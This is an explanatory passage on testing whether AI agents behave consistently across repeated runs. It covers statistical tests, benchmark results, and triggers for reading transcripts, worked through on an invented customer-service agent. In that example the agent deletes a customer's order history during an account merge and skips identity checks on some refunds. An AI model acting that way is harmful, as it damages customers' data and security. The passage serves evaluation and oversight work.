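In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose statistical tests of whether an agent behaves the same way across runs. They give the agent a task and several variants with changes that should not affect the result, such as reworded instructions or a different data format. They then score the similarity of every pair of outputs from 0 to 1 and average the scores. For example, if three of four runs pass and one fails, three of the six pairs agree and the task's consistency is 0.5.

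Their test for outputs asks whether an agent is perfectly consistent. With M tasks, average consistency U and standard deviation s across tasks, the statistic is

T = √M × (U − 1)/s,

and the test rejects perfect consistency at the 5% level if T is below −1.645. But a perfectly consistent agent never gives two different outputs, so a single disagreement already disproves the hypothesis. The test demands more than that. If j tasks out of many show the same amount of disagreement and the rest show none, T is about −√j, so the test needs at least three such tasks before it rejects. An agent that fails every run would also pass. The consistency score itself, with an interval, is more informative than the verdict.

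The researchers' test for actions is more useful because it compares one set of runs with another instead of with perfection. For each task it calculates

(average similarity among the original runs) + (average similarity among the variant runs) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Suppose runs within each set have an average similarity of 0.9, but runs from different sets only 0.6. The result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the variant has changed what the agent does. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is zero, which means the agent is erratic but no more so than before. The test then checks whether the average result over all tasks is further above zero than chance would explain. A developer could use the same calculation to compare two versions of an agent, as long as each version has at least two runs per task.

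Raj and colleagues measured consistency on three benchmarks for two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold. On a variant of SWE-Bench-Verified where the agent had to fetch the problem description from a simulated issue tracker, GPT-5-mini used its tools in almost the same proportions in each run (a similarity of 0.970) but in a rather different order (0.584). Different orders may be harmless, since an agent can often read two files in either order. When the researchers gave more weight to late actions, the order score rose to 0.736, which suggests that most of the variation came while the agent was still exploring. For Kimi-K2 on a data-processing benchmark, the same kind of weighting lowered the order score from 0.431 to 0.358. Differences near the end deserve more attention because the agent is usually producing its result by then.

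A consistency score can be hard to interpret unless the report states which runs it compares. When Kimi-K2 had to write function calls in XML instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.1% and its output consistency was 0.345. The agent failed predictably, because it kept writing malformed XML. Since nearly all of these runs had the same outcome, the low consistency score must come mostly from comparing them with the original runs.

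### Four triggers for closer inspection

The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs, but acknowledges that reading them all isn't always feasible. The evidence on repeated runs suggests four triggers for deciding which transcripts to read, though no one has validated them.

1. The agent does something severe in any run, however rarely.
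2. A high-stakes task has mixed outcomes.
3. The spread of outcomes on a task changes between versions of the agent.
4. The agent takes different actions to reach identical outcomes.

A severe event needs attention however rarely it occurs, because a small count is weak evidence of the true rate. If an agent deletes a customer record in one of 200 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. The transcript of that run may also reveal a cause that will recur whenever a particular situation arises.

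Mixed outcomes are only a moderately accurate sign of failure, so it makes sense for reviewers to focus on cases where a failure would do the most harm. An evaluator comparing versions should look at success counts as well as variances, because nine successes in ten runs and one in ten have the same variance. Differences in actions between runs can reveal that an agent skipped a check, even if the result wasn't affected. Raj and colleagues warn that comparing tool names can miss such differences, since two runs can call the same tool with different commands.

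The table applies the triggers to an invented customer-service agent with 20 tasks and 10 runs of each. A task counts as changed if its number of successes differs by at least five between versions. Its actions count as divergent if all ten runs had the same outcome but the agent used three or more different sequences of actions to reach it.

| Task | High stakes | Successes, old version | Successes, new version | Variance, new version | Action sequences | Trigger |
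|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give an order's status | | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | |
| 2. Explain the returns policy | | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Actions |
| 3. Change a delivery address | Yes | 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 2 | Mixed |
| 4. Cancel an unshipped order | | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | |
| 5. Refund an unopened item | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Actions |
| 6. Refund a damaged item | Yes | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | |
| 7. Refund part of an order | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
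| 8. Exchange a size | | 6 | 8 | 0.16 | 4 | |
| 9. Apply a discount code | | 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 6 | |
| 10. Resend an invoice | | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | |
| 11. Trace a lost parcel | | 5 | 6 | 0.24 | 5 | |
| 12. Change a payment card | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | |
| 13. Merge two accounts | Yes | 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 3 | Severe, mixed |
| 14. Close an account | Yes | 10 | 7 | 0.21 | 4 | Mixed |
| 15. Answer a product question | | 8 | 9 | 0.09 | 2 | |
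| 16. Book a courier | | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Change |
| 17. Suggest a substitute | | 3 | 6 | 0.24 | 7 | |
| 18. Correct a double charge | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | |
| 19. Add a gift message | | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | |
| 20. Pass on a legal complaint | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | |

Each version succeeds in 159 of 200 runs, or 79.5%, so the average success rate does not change. A rule that flags any task with a variance of at least 0.2 would select tasks 9, 11, 14 and 17. Three of these are low-stakes, and the rule would miss the account merger in which the agent deleted a customer's order history.

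The four triggers flag six tasks. The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that the agent looked up the returns policy in three different places, which is harmless. But it never checked the customer's identity in some of the refunds for unopened items. The courier task now fails every time because the courier company changed its booking form, so the fault isn't in the agent.

Task 7 sets off neither the triggers nor the variance rule. The agent mistakenly refunds the delivery fee in every run, always by the same steps, and the old version did the same. Only the success counts reveal the problem, so reviewers should also read at least one transcript from every task that the agent rarely or never solves. If the grader misread the refund policy in the same way as the agent, the row would show ten successes, and only a human check of passing runs would uncover the mistake.

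A task without a flag isn't necessarily safe either. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of task 12, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Cost, false alarms and uniform agents

Repeated runs use a lot of compute. The 60,000 coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, comparing two agents by running each 36 times on 500 tasks would take about 15 billion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this is a burden for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noise are more wasteful in the long run. Whether they are depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two similar prompts can tolerate a mistake, so three runs are enough if the wide interval they produce is reported.

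Evaluators can also divide a fixed budget of runs unevenly among tasks. Instead of running each task in the table ten times, they could run every task three times and the nine high-stakes tasks another 15 times, for a total of 195 runs. If all 18 runs of a high-stakes task were clean, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 15%, compared with 26% after ten clean runs. The overall score should then be the average of the tasks' success rates, because pooling all the runs would give the high-stakes tasks too much weight.

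False alarms are unavoidable with rules this sensitive. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine high-stakes tasks, ten runs of each have a 60% chance of producing at least one failure. With 50 runs of each, the chance is 99%, so a company that tested more thoroughly would get more alarms about the same agent. Someone should therefore read the transcripts after a flag, but the flag shouldn't by itself count as a failed test. Fixing the number of runs in advance also removes the temptation to stop while the results look good. The threshold for changes between versions produces fewer false alarms. Even for a task with a 50% success rate, chance alone would produce a difference of five or more only about 4% of the time.

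The objection about uniformity is harder to answer, because a developer under pressure to reduce variance can do so without improving the agent. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Over 1,000 requests spread evenly across the tasks, the first makes about 100 mistakes and the second 200. Yet the second has no variance between runs, and its pass^10 is 80%, compared with 35% for the first. Publishing pass@1 alongside pass^k at least shows the trade-off.

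The second, more uniform agent may still be the better choice. Princeton University points out in its comment that developers can target failures that always fall on the same identifiable tasks. If the company can recognise those requests and send them to its staff, the second agent will make no mistakes on the rest. Otherwise, the company is better off with the first agent.

Pressure to standardise an agent's actions carries a similar risk. A developer could remove the flag on task 5 by making the agent check the customer's identity every time, or by making it never check.
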